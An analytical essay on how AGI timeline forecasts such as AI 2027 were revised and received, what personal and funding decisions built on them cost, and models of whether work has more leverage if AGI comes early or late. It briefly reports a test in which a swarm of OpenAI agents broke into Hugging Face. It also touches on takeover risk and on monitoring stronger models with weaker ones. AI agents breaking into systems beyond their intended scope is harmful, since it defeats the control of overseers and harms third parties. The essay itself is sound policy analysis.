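In late 2025, a journalist interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety for MIT Technology Review. Most of them had slightly lengthened their timelines but had not changed their minds about the danger, according to *Obsolete*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said AGI at any time in the next 30 years would justify having many people work on safety. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, said, "Thank God we have more time."

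Russell and Toner's reply is a better argument for safety research than for emergency measures. An AI system that people cannot control is dangerous whether it arrives in 2027 or 2040, so a delay does not remove the reason to study the problem. The case for halting AI development immediately depends much more on the date, and it was weaker if AGI was 15 years away. Marcus also wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and says that even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot".

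### Was the title a mistake?

Lifland has since said that the name *AI 2027* drew more attention to the date than the team had expected. He told AXRP in August 2026 that some readers fixated on exactly 2027 or were annoyed that it was not the team's median forecast. He still thought the overall effect was good, because many people came to see that AGI could arrive quickly.

He also defended writing a detailed story at all. People often said that AI might take over but didn't work out how it would happen. A concrete sequence of events gives critics something specific to dispute and helps people who agree with it decide what to work on. It is also more likely than an abstract argument to hold a general reader's attention.

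The disadvantage of a detailed scenario is that every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Marcus objected in 2025 that the future would almost certainly not follow the scenario. That is true of every detailed scenario, and Lifland agrees. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AI develops. Choosing the most likely event at every point would not have solved the problem. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance each month, "nothing happens" is always the best guess for the next month, yet the chance of at least one such event in 30 months is about 60%. Lifland thinks the story probably contained too few surprises.

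He considered the results mixed. The scenario got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best tenth of cases, and he thinks people who entered AI safety because of it have a clearer idea of the threat. But he was disappointed that other people wrote so few good alternative scenarios, because encouraging them had been one of its main purposes.

These are good reasons to publish a scenario, but they don't require a year in the title. A less specific name might have attracted fewer readers, so the year may have brought the authors attention in 2025 and then hurt their reputation somewhat when they revised their dates. Nobody can measure either effect, because the scenario wasn't also published under another title.

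The AI Futures Project (2026) has continued to publish revisions and says it intends to update its forecasts regularly. Its April 2026 update, which moved dates earlier, was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Regular updates produce embarrassing headlines, but they let outsiders check whether the forecasters respond to evidence or always move their dates later.

### Did policy move because the dates did?

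The Trump administration opposed most AI regulation before GPT-5 came out. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, more than two months before *AI 2027* appeared. In July the Senate rejected a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for a decade. Trump tried to impose a similar rule by executive order in December, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. That order came after forecasters had moved their dates back, but its supporters had already wanted such a rule in the summer.

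Officials also opposed regulation for reasons that did not depend on when AGI would arrive. In his August post, Sacks said the most likely AI dystopia was one in which companies and the state worked together to censor people, and that competition between companies made this harder. In November, Republicans argued against state AI laws on the grounds that rules on "algorithmic discrimination" would force political bias into AI models, according to Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*.

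Sacks still treated the doomers as influential. In November 2025, he blamed public dislike of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). In January 2026, shortly after the headlines about Kokotajlo's new dates, he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

Krishnan's case is the clearest evidence that the revisions reached the White House. But he had dismissed imminent AGI before Kokotajlo's November statement, so the revision confirmed his existing view. It may also have made that view easier to defend to colleagues. Kokotajlo thought in late 2025 that AI policy was "getting worse", and called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Other advocates feared that Washington's reaction to GPT-5 put existing safety measures at risk.

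California's governor still signed SB 53, which Obsolete calls the first major American AI safety bill, in September 2025, less than two months after GPT-5's release. Legislators had begun work on it much earlier, so the signing shows only that disappointment with GPT-5 did not stop a bill that was already well advanced.

Public concern did not depend on belief in imminent AGI either. In December, Fortune (2025) described a backlash among people who thought AI had stalled or was producing "useless slop". By March 2026, according to Dispatches, Trump was accepting some regulation, including measures on child safety and electricity prices, in response to public discontent before the midterm elections. Such measures do little to prevent loss of control, the main danger *AI 2027* warned about. The later dates could therefore have weakened support for rules about AGI even as support for AI regulation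 in general grew.

Measuring that effect would require surveying the same officials or voters before and after they learned of the new forecasts. Neither Sacks nor Marcus cites such a survey. Opposition to regulation began before the forecasts moved later, but that does not show whether the later dates strengthened it.

### Did officials believe the warnings too much?

Marcus also makes nearly the opposite criticism in his 2026 essay, arguing that people who wanted to slow AI down had sped it up, because their warnings advertised its power. He says AI companies raised more money and the White House came to see language models as essential to the nation's survival. His main example is a dispute between Anthropic and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. By Marcus's account, Anthropic resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without human oversight, and Hegseth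 turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

This is hard to reconcile with the "crying wolf" argument unless officials accepted the warning that AI would soon be immensely powerful but rejected the warning that it might escape human control. Those beliefs would encourage a race, and a later AGI date would not necessarily end it, since a government could still want the best AI available. But a defence department may also want a tool because it is already useful, and company leaders were making even bolder claims about AGI than most safety advocates. Marcus offers no evidence that separates the advocates' influence from these other causes.

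### How did attention return in 2026?

Missed dates do not seem to have discredited the forecasters for good, since the press was still interested in their next proposal. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project gave Axios an early look at an essay that called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The essay, by Kokotajlo and five others, proposed slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced the project as the group whose first essay the vice-president had read, and did not treat the revised dates as disqualifying. By then the group's forecasts had moved earlier again, and coding agents had made rapid progress much easier to see.

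Incidents may have persuaded some people whom forecasts had not. That same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who had found arguments about extinction intellectually convincing since 2022 but who, until the attack, had remained sceptical "deep down" that anything like extinction could happen within a few years. This is only one person, who was already involved in AI safety, but the account doesn't attribute the change to anyone's revised AGI date.

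By September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* was explaining extinction scenarios to a general audience. The estimates it cited for the chance of catastrophe ranged from 10–20% (the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.99% (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). It also noted that the 2026 International AI Safety Report had found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Hinton described giving any such number as "just making a wild guess".

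Press attention returned within about a year of Sacks's post. In the fable, the villagers ignore the boy when the wolf comes, but here people paid more attention as the evidence of danger grew. Attention doesn't guarantee influence over policy, however, and advocates might have had more of both if nobody had associated them with 2027. The recovery is also weak evidence about what would have happened if AI progress had really slowed, because advocates would then have had no new incidents or better models to point to.

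The forecasts of November 2026 put more of the reader's trust at risk than *AI 2027* did, because the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will *probably* arrive in 2027. Under the formula above, a forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance keeps 29% of the reader's trust if it doesn't happen, compared with 39% for forecaster A. If governments or companies substantially slow AI development, the forecasters will not have been wrong, but they will have to remind people that they assumed no such slowdown, a condition readers may overlook as easily as the first footnote of *AI 2027*.

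## What did plans built on AGI by 2027 cost?

Forecasters had risked their reputations on early dates, but other people had acted on them. Some left university or stopped saving for retirement, and some funders reportedly turned down research that would take too long to help. Most of the evidence about what people lost as a result comes from individuals, several of whom made their choices before 2027 became a widely discussed date in 2025.

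### What counts as a cost?

A sensible decision can still turn out badly. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. He thinks it would be irresponsible for the mayor to carry on as if it won't. If the mayor instead paid to move the hospital and the volcano stayed quiet, the money would have been wasted, but the decision would still have been reasonable. Likewise, someone who gave AGI a 37% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, as forecaster A did, had good reason to prepare for it, even if AGI didn't arrive by then.

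The loss from a plan built on AGI by 2027 is the value of what the person would otherwise have done, minus what the plan achieved and anything they can still recover. A researcher who drops a slow project for a quick one keeps their skills and contacts, and the quick results may stay useful for years. Time is harder to recover when each step has to wait for the last. Hiring more staff won't shorten a study that must follow children for ten years. Training and savings are also worth less when they come late, because the person has fewer years to benefit from them.

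It is also too early to say that plans built on AGI by 2027 got the date wrong. METR's report on Anthropic and the forecasts that followed it in November 2026 made that date seem more likely than it had in January.

### Students who left or thought about leaving

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and later left. She told Forbes she was "concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return. She gave up the rest of her degree but started work sooner on the problem that worried her. If MIT would readmit her, she could still finish the degree, and most of the loss would be the delay.

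Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who co-wrote the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, told Forbes he thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy perhaps five or six. He argued that this gave students an economic reason to leave university, since each year there would use up a large part of their remaining working life.

His argument depends heavily on the date. Suppose a student needs d more years to graduate, AI will end their career in N years, and a degree makes each working year more valuable by a fraction g. Finishing the degree is worthwhile if:

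g > d / (N − d)

If a student has two years of study left and their career will end five years from now, finishing the degree is worthwhile only if it makes each working year at least 67% more valuable. The threshold falls to 25% if the career ends in ten years and to 5% if it ends in 40. A student who leaves because of a five-year forecast could therefore be making a serious mistake if their career ends in 40 years, but a much smaller one if it ends in ten.

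Another undergraduate, due to graduate in 2028, wrote in *How do I plan my life* that they were "highly considering dropping out of college, or at least switching majors". They cited a 48% chance of AGI before 2028 on the prediction market Manifold and a Metaculus median of 2030. But they also feared that existing AI would make programming jobs scarce even without AGI. Public forecasts were influencing this student's plans, but the student had not yet given anything up.

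### Retirement savings

*No one in my org puts money in their pension* is a memoir by someone who organised events on AI policy in London. At a party in 2022, an alignment researcher told the author that none of his colleagues paid more than the minimum into their pensions, despite government incentives, because they doubted they would need the money. This is a second-hand claim about one workplace, and the author describes their own memory as "so so". Several readers who worked on AI risks replied that they were still saving, while another reader regretted ever having paid into a pension after seeing Google's Gemini 1.5 model.

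Suppose a 25-year-old skips pension contributions of $5,000 a year for two years, and investments grow 5% a year after inflation. At 65 they will have about $69,000 less. If they still have the money at 27, they can close the gap by investing about $10,800. If they have spent it, they must make up the difference from later income. In either case, they permanently lose any matching contributions their employer would have made.

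A simple rule would have avoided the worst of this. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* recommends estimating the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time you retire, and saving that percentage of the normal amount. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, which Ord reproduces, still put the chance that AI would not match top human experts until after 2050 at more than 10%. Someone who shared that forecast and planned to retire in 2050 would therefore save at least a tenth of the usual amount.

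The rule assumes that savings are worthless once transformative AI arrives, which may be wrong. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which wealthier households will control more of the AI labour. Households compete for this control in advance, so expecting transformative AI makes them want to save much more. According to the paper, the model's extreme predictions probably overstate what people would do. Still, people who stopped saving could regret it even if AGI arrives on time, provided that humans survive and keep their property.

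Savers also had less reason than some assumed to fear locking their money away. According to one reply to the memoir, Americans with a Roth 401(k), a retirement account funded with taxed income, can often move the money to another account and withdraw their contributions early. Creditors usually can't take money in retirement accounts in a bankruptcy.

Broader data on saving exist, but they concern fear of losing a job. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* uses a survey of about 1,300 household heads across the United States. The share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their income in the coming year rose from 11% in December 2024 to 21% in December 2025. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this, after adjusting for income and other differences.

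Economists would normally expect worried workers to save more, as a precaution. The Boston Fed suggests many of them may already have been short of money. Among all workers in 2025, 35% of those who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11% of other workers. So we can't tell from the survey how many people stopped saving because they expected AGI.

### Distress

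In February 2023, the pension memoir's author felt "a vague sense of impending doom most mornings" and pictured swarms of drones over East London rooftops. They were unsure of the cause. They had been reading post after post about AI timelines, but it was also winter, they were prone to anxiety, and they had not secured funding for their project. The memoir describes distress rather than burnout, and its author later organised a well-attended event on AI governance.

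The memoir also describes a doctoral student in machine learning who felt lonely and "a bit crazy" because nobody in his lab took the danger seriously. A year later he had given up the doctorate, which seems to have been good for him. He felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him.

### Did funders turn down slow projects?

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that people trying to prevent human extinction put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. He used to work on AI alignment and now promotes reprogenetics, which means choosing or editing the genes of future children. He hopes it will produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment or find another way to avoid disaster. He says funders have told him several times that they don't want to pay for this because AGI is coming too soon for it to matter.

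This is the clearest report of a funding decision that depended on early AGI, but it is Tsvi's paraphrase of private conversations, and he has a stake in the matter. A 2025 appeal for the Berkeley Genomics Project, which he co-founded, asked for up to two years of his salary and said that minimal funding would pay for his apartment for another month. Funders could have had other reasons to refuse. The appeal acknowledged that he had no track record on similar projects, Tsvi himself calls the field somewhat taboo, and one reader objected that it repeated the errors of the eugenics movement and that side effects could take decades to measure.

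In his *FAQ* on the subject, from August 2026, Tsvi concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, because the children would still be growing up. He argues that it is worth funding anyway because AGI might take much longer. Suppose AGI has a constant chance h of arriving each year and would be catastrophic, and that reprogenetics would remove the danger once it had matured. Having it ready in 40 years instead of 50 would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by:

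(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

If h is 5%, AGI will probably arrive within 14 years, but the project still lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. If h is 10%, it lowers the risk by about 1 point.

Assuming the same chance of AGI every year may even understate the benefit of finishing sooner for someone who expects AGI soon. Wiblin's argument about chips and money implies that if AGI hasn't arrived by about 2032, the yearly chance falls. If the chance is 10% each year from 2027 to 2032 and 4% each year after that, finishing ten years sooner would reduce the risk by about 4.4 percentage points.

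But these figures are far too high for a refused grant, because a grant to a small organisation would not bring the technology forward by ten years. If the grant brought it forward by two, from year 50 to year 48, the reduction at a 5% yearly chance would be 0.8 percentage points. If the technology had a one-in-ten chance of working as Tsvi hopes, the reduction would fall to 0.08 points. Even this is a lot for a small grant if human survival is at stake, but it depends on guesses about alignment and genetics that funders could reasonably reject. The *FAQ* also deliberately leaves out how more intelligent people might make AI more dangerous.

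### Books, new fields and other slow work

Ord says the possibility of early AGI held back his own work. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, he thought AGI might be too close for another book to be worth writing. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have a real effect, and he sees only a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

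Other slow projects have had large effects. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago Ord met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called AI governance that Ord had never heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord picked successes as his examples, and many new organisations and fields come to nothing, so these cases don't show how much the average slow project achieves.

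Ord suspects that people working on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or more. He guesses that when such a project would otherwise be someone's best option, it still is about half the time after they account for early AGI. Tsvi goes further and regrets struggling with alignment a decade ago when he could have started work on human intelligence. He expects others to have similar regrets in ten years. His regret is only partly about when AGI will arrive, because it comes from thinking that alignment is too hard for people as they are now.

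In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi, the AI researcher Abram Demski defended short timelines. Like Kokotajlo, he thought AI could speed up AI research before it matched people at everything else. He admitted that his forecasts had depended heavily on who he had talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked with Tsvi and less than ten years away after he talked with Kokotajlo. A forecast this unstable is a poor reason to abandon a project that would be hard to restart, though it can still help someone choose next month's work.

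Some critics also count the money that could have gone to other causes. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* adds that even a lawful, well-argued pause could do harm if AGI was never close, because the restricted systems might have helped economic growth and medical research. The commenter does not estimate the size of either loss.

### What did people gain by acting early?

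The people who moved into AI safety in 2025 had more than a year's experience when METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. Blair was one of them, and others had joined because of *AI 2027*. Ord thinks work on AI safety and governance is more valuable while few people are doing it, and that this sometimes outweighs the risk that a slow project finishes too late. A commenter on Ord's essay argues that most people should focus on early AGI, partly because it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one.

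METR's time-horizon scale is a good example of useful early work. When coding agents improved sharply in December 2025, analysts could use it to compare them with six years of earlier models. But someone who expected AGI in 2035 would also have wanted the measurements to start as early as possible, so only part of the benefit of early work can be credited to the 2027 forecast.

Whether the field as a whole gained or lost from planning for AGI by 2027 is still a matter of judgement. Measuring the overall effect would require knowing who worked on what, who paid for it, and what they would have done otherwise. Tsvi says that the existing mix of projects isn't written down "in any 1 place or in any 10 places". Ord sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, and wonders whether the field has gone beyond insuring against early AGI and is now betting on it. He isn't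 sure, because the full range of work is hard to know.

### How much does the answer depend on when AGI comes?

To a reader who expects AGI within two years, most of these choices look sound. On that view, the funders were right to refuse to fund reprogenetics, a new book would have come out too late, and a student who left to do useful safety work gained time when it mattered most. The decision to stop saving is the most doubtful, because money could be worth more than ever in an economy run by AI.

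For a reader confident that AGI will arrive around 2036, the most serious delays are to projects that take five to ten years. A book or research field started in 2025 could have had an effect by the early 2030s, and starting it in 2027 leaves two fewer years for it to help. Two years of missed pension contributions are much easier to make up. The refusal to fund reprogenetics would still have done almost no harm, because children born in 2030 would be only six when AGI arrived.

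But 2036 might be only the reader's median. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the chance that it hasn't arrived halves every ten years, to one in 16 after 40 years and one in 32 after 50. Under that assumption, having reprogenetics ready ten years sooner would lower the risk by about 3 percentage points in Tsvi's model. So whether the funders made a serious mistake depends more on how much probability they should have given to AGI taking several decades than on the most likely date.

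## Is work worth more if AGI comes soon?

Someone who thinks AGI is twice as likely around 2035 as in 2027 might still do more good by preparing for 2027, if their work would help more than twice as much in that case. The leverage of a unit of effort is the good it can be expected to do if AGI arrives at a given time, setting aside how likely that time is. The term comes from Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a January note from a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI. To compare projects, a planner multiplies each one's leverage at every possible date by the probability of that date, and adds up the results:

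expected good = P₁·L₁ + P₂·L₂ + P₃·L₃ + …

Planners need to consider both probability and leverage. If they used only probability, they would prepare for the most likely date of AGI even if nothing useful could be done about it, and if they used only leverage, they might prepare for a date when AGI will almost certainly not arrive.

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on the blog of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, works through a career decision this way. A student could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, and would then do 40% more good each year until the end of 2036. The post uses Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then multiplies each share by a guess at leverage:

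| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

If the student would miss all the decisions before 2029, the degree costs 15 points before weighting and gains 40% of the next 45, or 18, so it is narrowly worthwhile. After weighting, it costs 44 points and gains only 17. Any early leverage above 1.2 is enough to reverse the decision, so the advice could hold even if the guess of 3 is much too high. Multiplier says that guess, which comes from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, could be totally wrong.

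### Why might early dates offer more leverage?

If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each person's contribution should matter more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this argument into a model. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten, so that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth half as much if everyone else will do twice as much. He compared work aimed at AGI within 20 years with work aimed at AGI 20 to 70 years away:

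V(soon) / V(later) = [P(soon) / P(later)] · [n(soon) / n(later)] · [R(later) / R(soon)]

P is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be, and R is the total work people will have done before they need a solution. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so work aimed at early AGI looked about three times as valuable even though early AGI seemed less than a quarter as likely.

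The guesses for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, with the other medians unchanged, work aimed at later AGI would be about twice as valuable. The ratio also depends on what other people work on. If Ord is right that appeals for work on very short timelines far outnumber those for long ones, early AGI is less neglected than a simple count of the years suggests.

The circumstances of early AGI are also easier to foresee. If it comes in the next few years, today's leading companies will probably build it with something like today's methods, under politicians who are already in office. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own timelines were getting shorter, asked others in the field, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* Someone pointed out in reply that people concerned about safety already worked at the companies likely to build early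 AGI. A later project might belong to a less sympathetic company or a national government.

Many people also think AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is more likely if AGI comes soon. Forethought thinks so because progress after AGI would probably be faster in that case. The most promising defences use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, and monitoring works less well when the gap in capability is large. On the other hand, early AGI is more likely to come from models like today's, which learn a good deal about human values from human writing and so might be unusually easy to align. Forethought still expects the risk to be lower if AGI comes later.

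A higher risk doesn't always mean that work can reduce it more. In one common model, the logistic, a small effort e changes the chance p of avoiding takeover by about:

Δp = p · (1 − p) · e

The effect is largest when p is 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%. Suppose the risk is 50% if AGI comes early and 10% if it comes late. The same effort then does almost three times as much good in the early case. If the risk is 90% early and 50% late, it does almost three times as much good in the late case. Delaney lists both conclusions in *What timelines to act on*. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall should expect most of the danger to come from unusually early AGI and should work on that. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely might do better to work on the later dates, when there is some hope, even if they agree that early AGI is more dangerous.

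Delaney adds that it is easier to switch from planning for early AGI to planning for late AGI than the reverse, since people who learn that AGI is further off have time to make a new plan. A commenter on Ord's essay similarly expects that work aimed at early AGI will more often stay useful if AGI comes late than work aimed at late AGI will if it comes early. Building a movement is an exception, because it takes years and nobody can rush it at the end.

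### Why might later dates offer more leverage?

People who want to reduce the risk may have far more money, staff and knowledge by 2035. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by 2 to 6, and 18 years by 6 to 56. The upper figures are hard to believe, and some of the past growth didn't last. The money committed to the community's causes grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, but only 24% without the fortune from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

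Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption about difficulty, someone whose capacity grows at the same rate as the field's total work will make the same difference in 2035 as in 2027. If the field's total work grows by 20% a year, it will be 4.3 times as large after eight years. A senior researcher already at the height of their influence would then have about 4.3 times as much effect on early AGI as on later AGI. A student who expects to be ten times as influential by 2035 would have more than twice as much effect on later AGI as on early AGI. Delaney lists this as a reason for many people to favour later dates, because much of the field is still junior.

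Cotton-Barratt made a second model for work that attracts other people to a problem, who then attract still more. In this model, adding 1% to all the work done so far means 1% more work whenever AGI arrives, so the large amount of work still to come no longer reduces the value of work aimed at later AGI. With the researchers' median guesses, work aimed at later AGI came out about one and a half times as valuable. He treated the two models as opposite extremes and expected the truth to lie between them.

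Some work also has to happen in a fixed order. An international agreement may require years of talks before anyone can negotiate its text. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for state office who might later reach national office. Delaney says that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI has more reason to plan for a date after it leaves office.

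Slow research may depend less on AGI coming late than these examples do. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a very incomplete line of research could be useful if AGI comes soon, because people could hand it to AIs to finish. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AIs' judgement about what to study. This is a good reason to write down unfinished ideas, but the argument depends on there being a period when AI can continue the research and is still under control. Forethought expects that period to be short if AGI comes in 2027. Nesov's argument also doesn't apply to a political career that has only just begun.

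### How does Forethought compare 2027, 2035 and 2045?

Most of these arguments concern how much someone can reduce the risk of takeover. Forethought's note adds that avoiding takeover could be worth more at some dates than at others, because the future that follows might be better or worse. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research:

| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
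|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | A current leading US company | Probably the US, possibly China | The US or China, about equally likely |
| Progress afterwards | Very fast, mostly through better software | Slower | Slower still |
| State of the world | Little AI use by governments or outside software; no binding international agreements | A decade's experience with AI at least as good as today's | AI long established throughout the economy |

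Later dates for AGI go with slower progress partly because AI can speed up its own development in several ways. Improving software is quick, designing better chips takes longer, and building more chip factories takes longest. The quicker processes are likely to be automated first, so an early surge would probably come from software alone. Later dates would also suggest that each improvement is harder to make.

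Forethought then separates two ways to improve the long-run future:

- **Takeover impact** is the reduction in takeover risk, multiplied by the value of a future without takeover.
- **Trajectory impact** is the improvement in that future, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

If P is the chance of avoiding takeover and K is the value of the future that follows, the total gain from some piece of work is:

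ΔEV = (P′ − P) · K + P′ · (K′ − K)

The marked values are those after the work is done. The left-hand product is takeover impact, and the right-hand product is trajectory impact. A future after takeover counts as zero, and the best achievable future counts as one.

To estimate K, Mia and Will, who wrote the note, assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. They then estimated the chance of clearing each of four hurdles, assuming humanity had avoided takeover and cleared the hurdles listed above it. Mia's figure comes first in each cell.

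| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding serious failures of moral reflection or compromise | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
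| All four (K) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Mia's reasoning about concentrated power shows why AGI in 2035 looks better than in 2027 or 2045. For AGI in 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can resist it, and China a 10% chance. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 22% if the United States wins, mainly through a coup, and at about 50% if China wins. The total risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%. For AGI in 2035, slower progress and better preparation cut the American coup risk to 10%, but China's chance of winning rises to 30%, and the total is about 20%. For AGI in 2045, China's chance is 50%, which raises the total risk even though the coup risk falls further.

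Forethought concludes that a future without takeover is worth 30–50% more if full automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027, and 55–90% more than if it comes by 2045. The 90% figure seems to come from an arithmetic error, since the note gives Mia's 2045 value as 0.14 but her four probabilities multiply to 0.157. Multiplying out both sets of estimates changes the second range to about 60–75%.

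### How large a difference does this make?

Suppose the 2035 future is worth 1.4 times the 2027 one, which is between Mia's figure and Will's. If the two dates are equally likely, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 does as much good as reducing it by 1.4 points in 2027. If they aren't equally likely, the reduction r that someone would need to achieve in 2027 is:

r(2027) = 1.4 · [P(2035) / P(2027)] · r(2035)

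One point in 2035 is worth 2.8 points in 2027 if AGI is twice as likely to arrive in 2035 as in 2027, but only 0.7 points if AGI is twice as likely to arrive in 2027. Forecasters often disagree by more than a factor of two about the probability of early AGI, so for many people that disagreement will matter more than Forethought's whole adjustment.

The adjustment depends mostly on the last two hurdles. Without them, the 2035 future would be worth only 4% more than the 2027 one on Mia's figures and 6% more on Will's. These two hurdles are also the hardest to estimate. Mia calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and Will says he is particularly unsure about moral reflection. In Mia's estimates, 2045 is worse than 2035 mostly because of failures of reflection, while in Will's it is mostly because of the values of the people in power.

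The assumption about China affects the totals less than one might expect. If the risk of extreme concentration after a Chinese victory were 25% instead of 50%, Mia's 2035 future would still be worth about 1.7 times her 2045 one. But both authors' views of China also partly shape their guesses about values, so a reader who rejects those views would have to change more than one row.

Forethought's reason to favour 2035 depends on a view about what makes a future valuable. It disappears for someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and doesn't much mind whether the future is close to the best possible. That person would count little besides the row about catastrophes, where 2027 comes out 1–2% ahead of 2035 because the world would spend fewer years exposed to dangerous technology before it had superintelligence to help.

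Mia and Will had expected the future to be better the later AGI came, until they saw how much a larger role for China might matter. They say that making the estimates "on a different day" could easily have put 2027 first. The formula still holds if the estimates change, and it shows that the size of a risk reduction is not enough to decide which date to work on.

### Who should work on which date?

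For people trying to prevent takeover, Forethought thinks leverage is highest if AGI is two to ten years away. It suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now should focus on the early end of that range. Skilled people would be scarcer than money then, because there would be little time to train others. The senior researcher in the earlier example would have 4.3 times as much effect on takeover risk in 2027 as in 2035, and dividing by 1.4 still leaves about three times as much leverage. The advice therefore seems fairly robust for this group, unless they think early AGI is very unlikely or that takeover would be nearly unavoidable if AGI came early.

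Forethought, by contrast, advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2028, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. If progress is slower after AGI, funders might also be able to run large numbers of human-level AI researchers while people can still control them. A funder could run as many equally skilled copies as it could afford, without recruiting each one.

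That doesn't mean funders should hold on to their money until the 2030s. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argued in 2022 that the community should probably be spending more straight away, although several earlier analyses had favoured investing first and spending later. Funders can spend now on work that pays off later, since an organisation that would be most useful in 2035 may need its first grant in 2026. Waiting to buy AI labour is also risky, because it depends on a long period between human-level AI and superintelligence, and on AI companies being willing to sell enough of that labour.

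Forethought thinks that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, have the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away. Their work matters only if humanity avoids AI takeover. Suppose the chance of avoiding it is 60% if AGI comes in 2027 and 90% if it comes in 2045. The same improvement is then worth 1.5 times as much in 2045. But if the chances are 90% and 95%, it is worth only 6% more, so anyone who thinks takeover is unlikely has little reason to focus on scenarios where AGI comes later.

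Forethought is also unsure whether people could achieve as large an improvement later. They would understand the problems better, since researchers have only recently begun to study some of them, such as AI-enabled coups, in depth. But they would probably have less influence over a government project, or one in China, than they have over today's American companies. The commenter on Ord's essay considers this the best argument for later dates, but doubts that so much of the field's work should aim at improving the future in these ways. The commenter also doubts that such work has more leverage if AGI is late.

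Readers of these posts also disagreed about how the field divides its attention. One thought that people in AI safety give medium and long timelines much too little, perhaps for social reasons. Another found a simpler argument more convincing than anything on Delaney's list: work for early AGI has to happen now, whereas little is lost by delaying the work if AGI is far off. That holds for a research project that a team could start in 2032 and finish in a year, but not for building a community of AI safety researchers in China, which Forethought expects to take a long time and to matter most if AGI comes late.

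## How can a plan allow for many possible dates?

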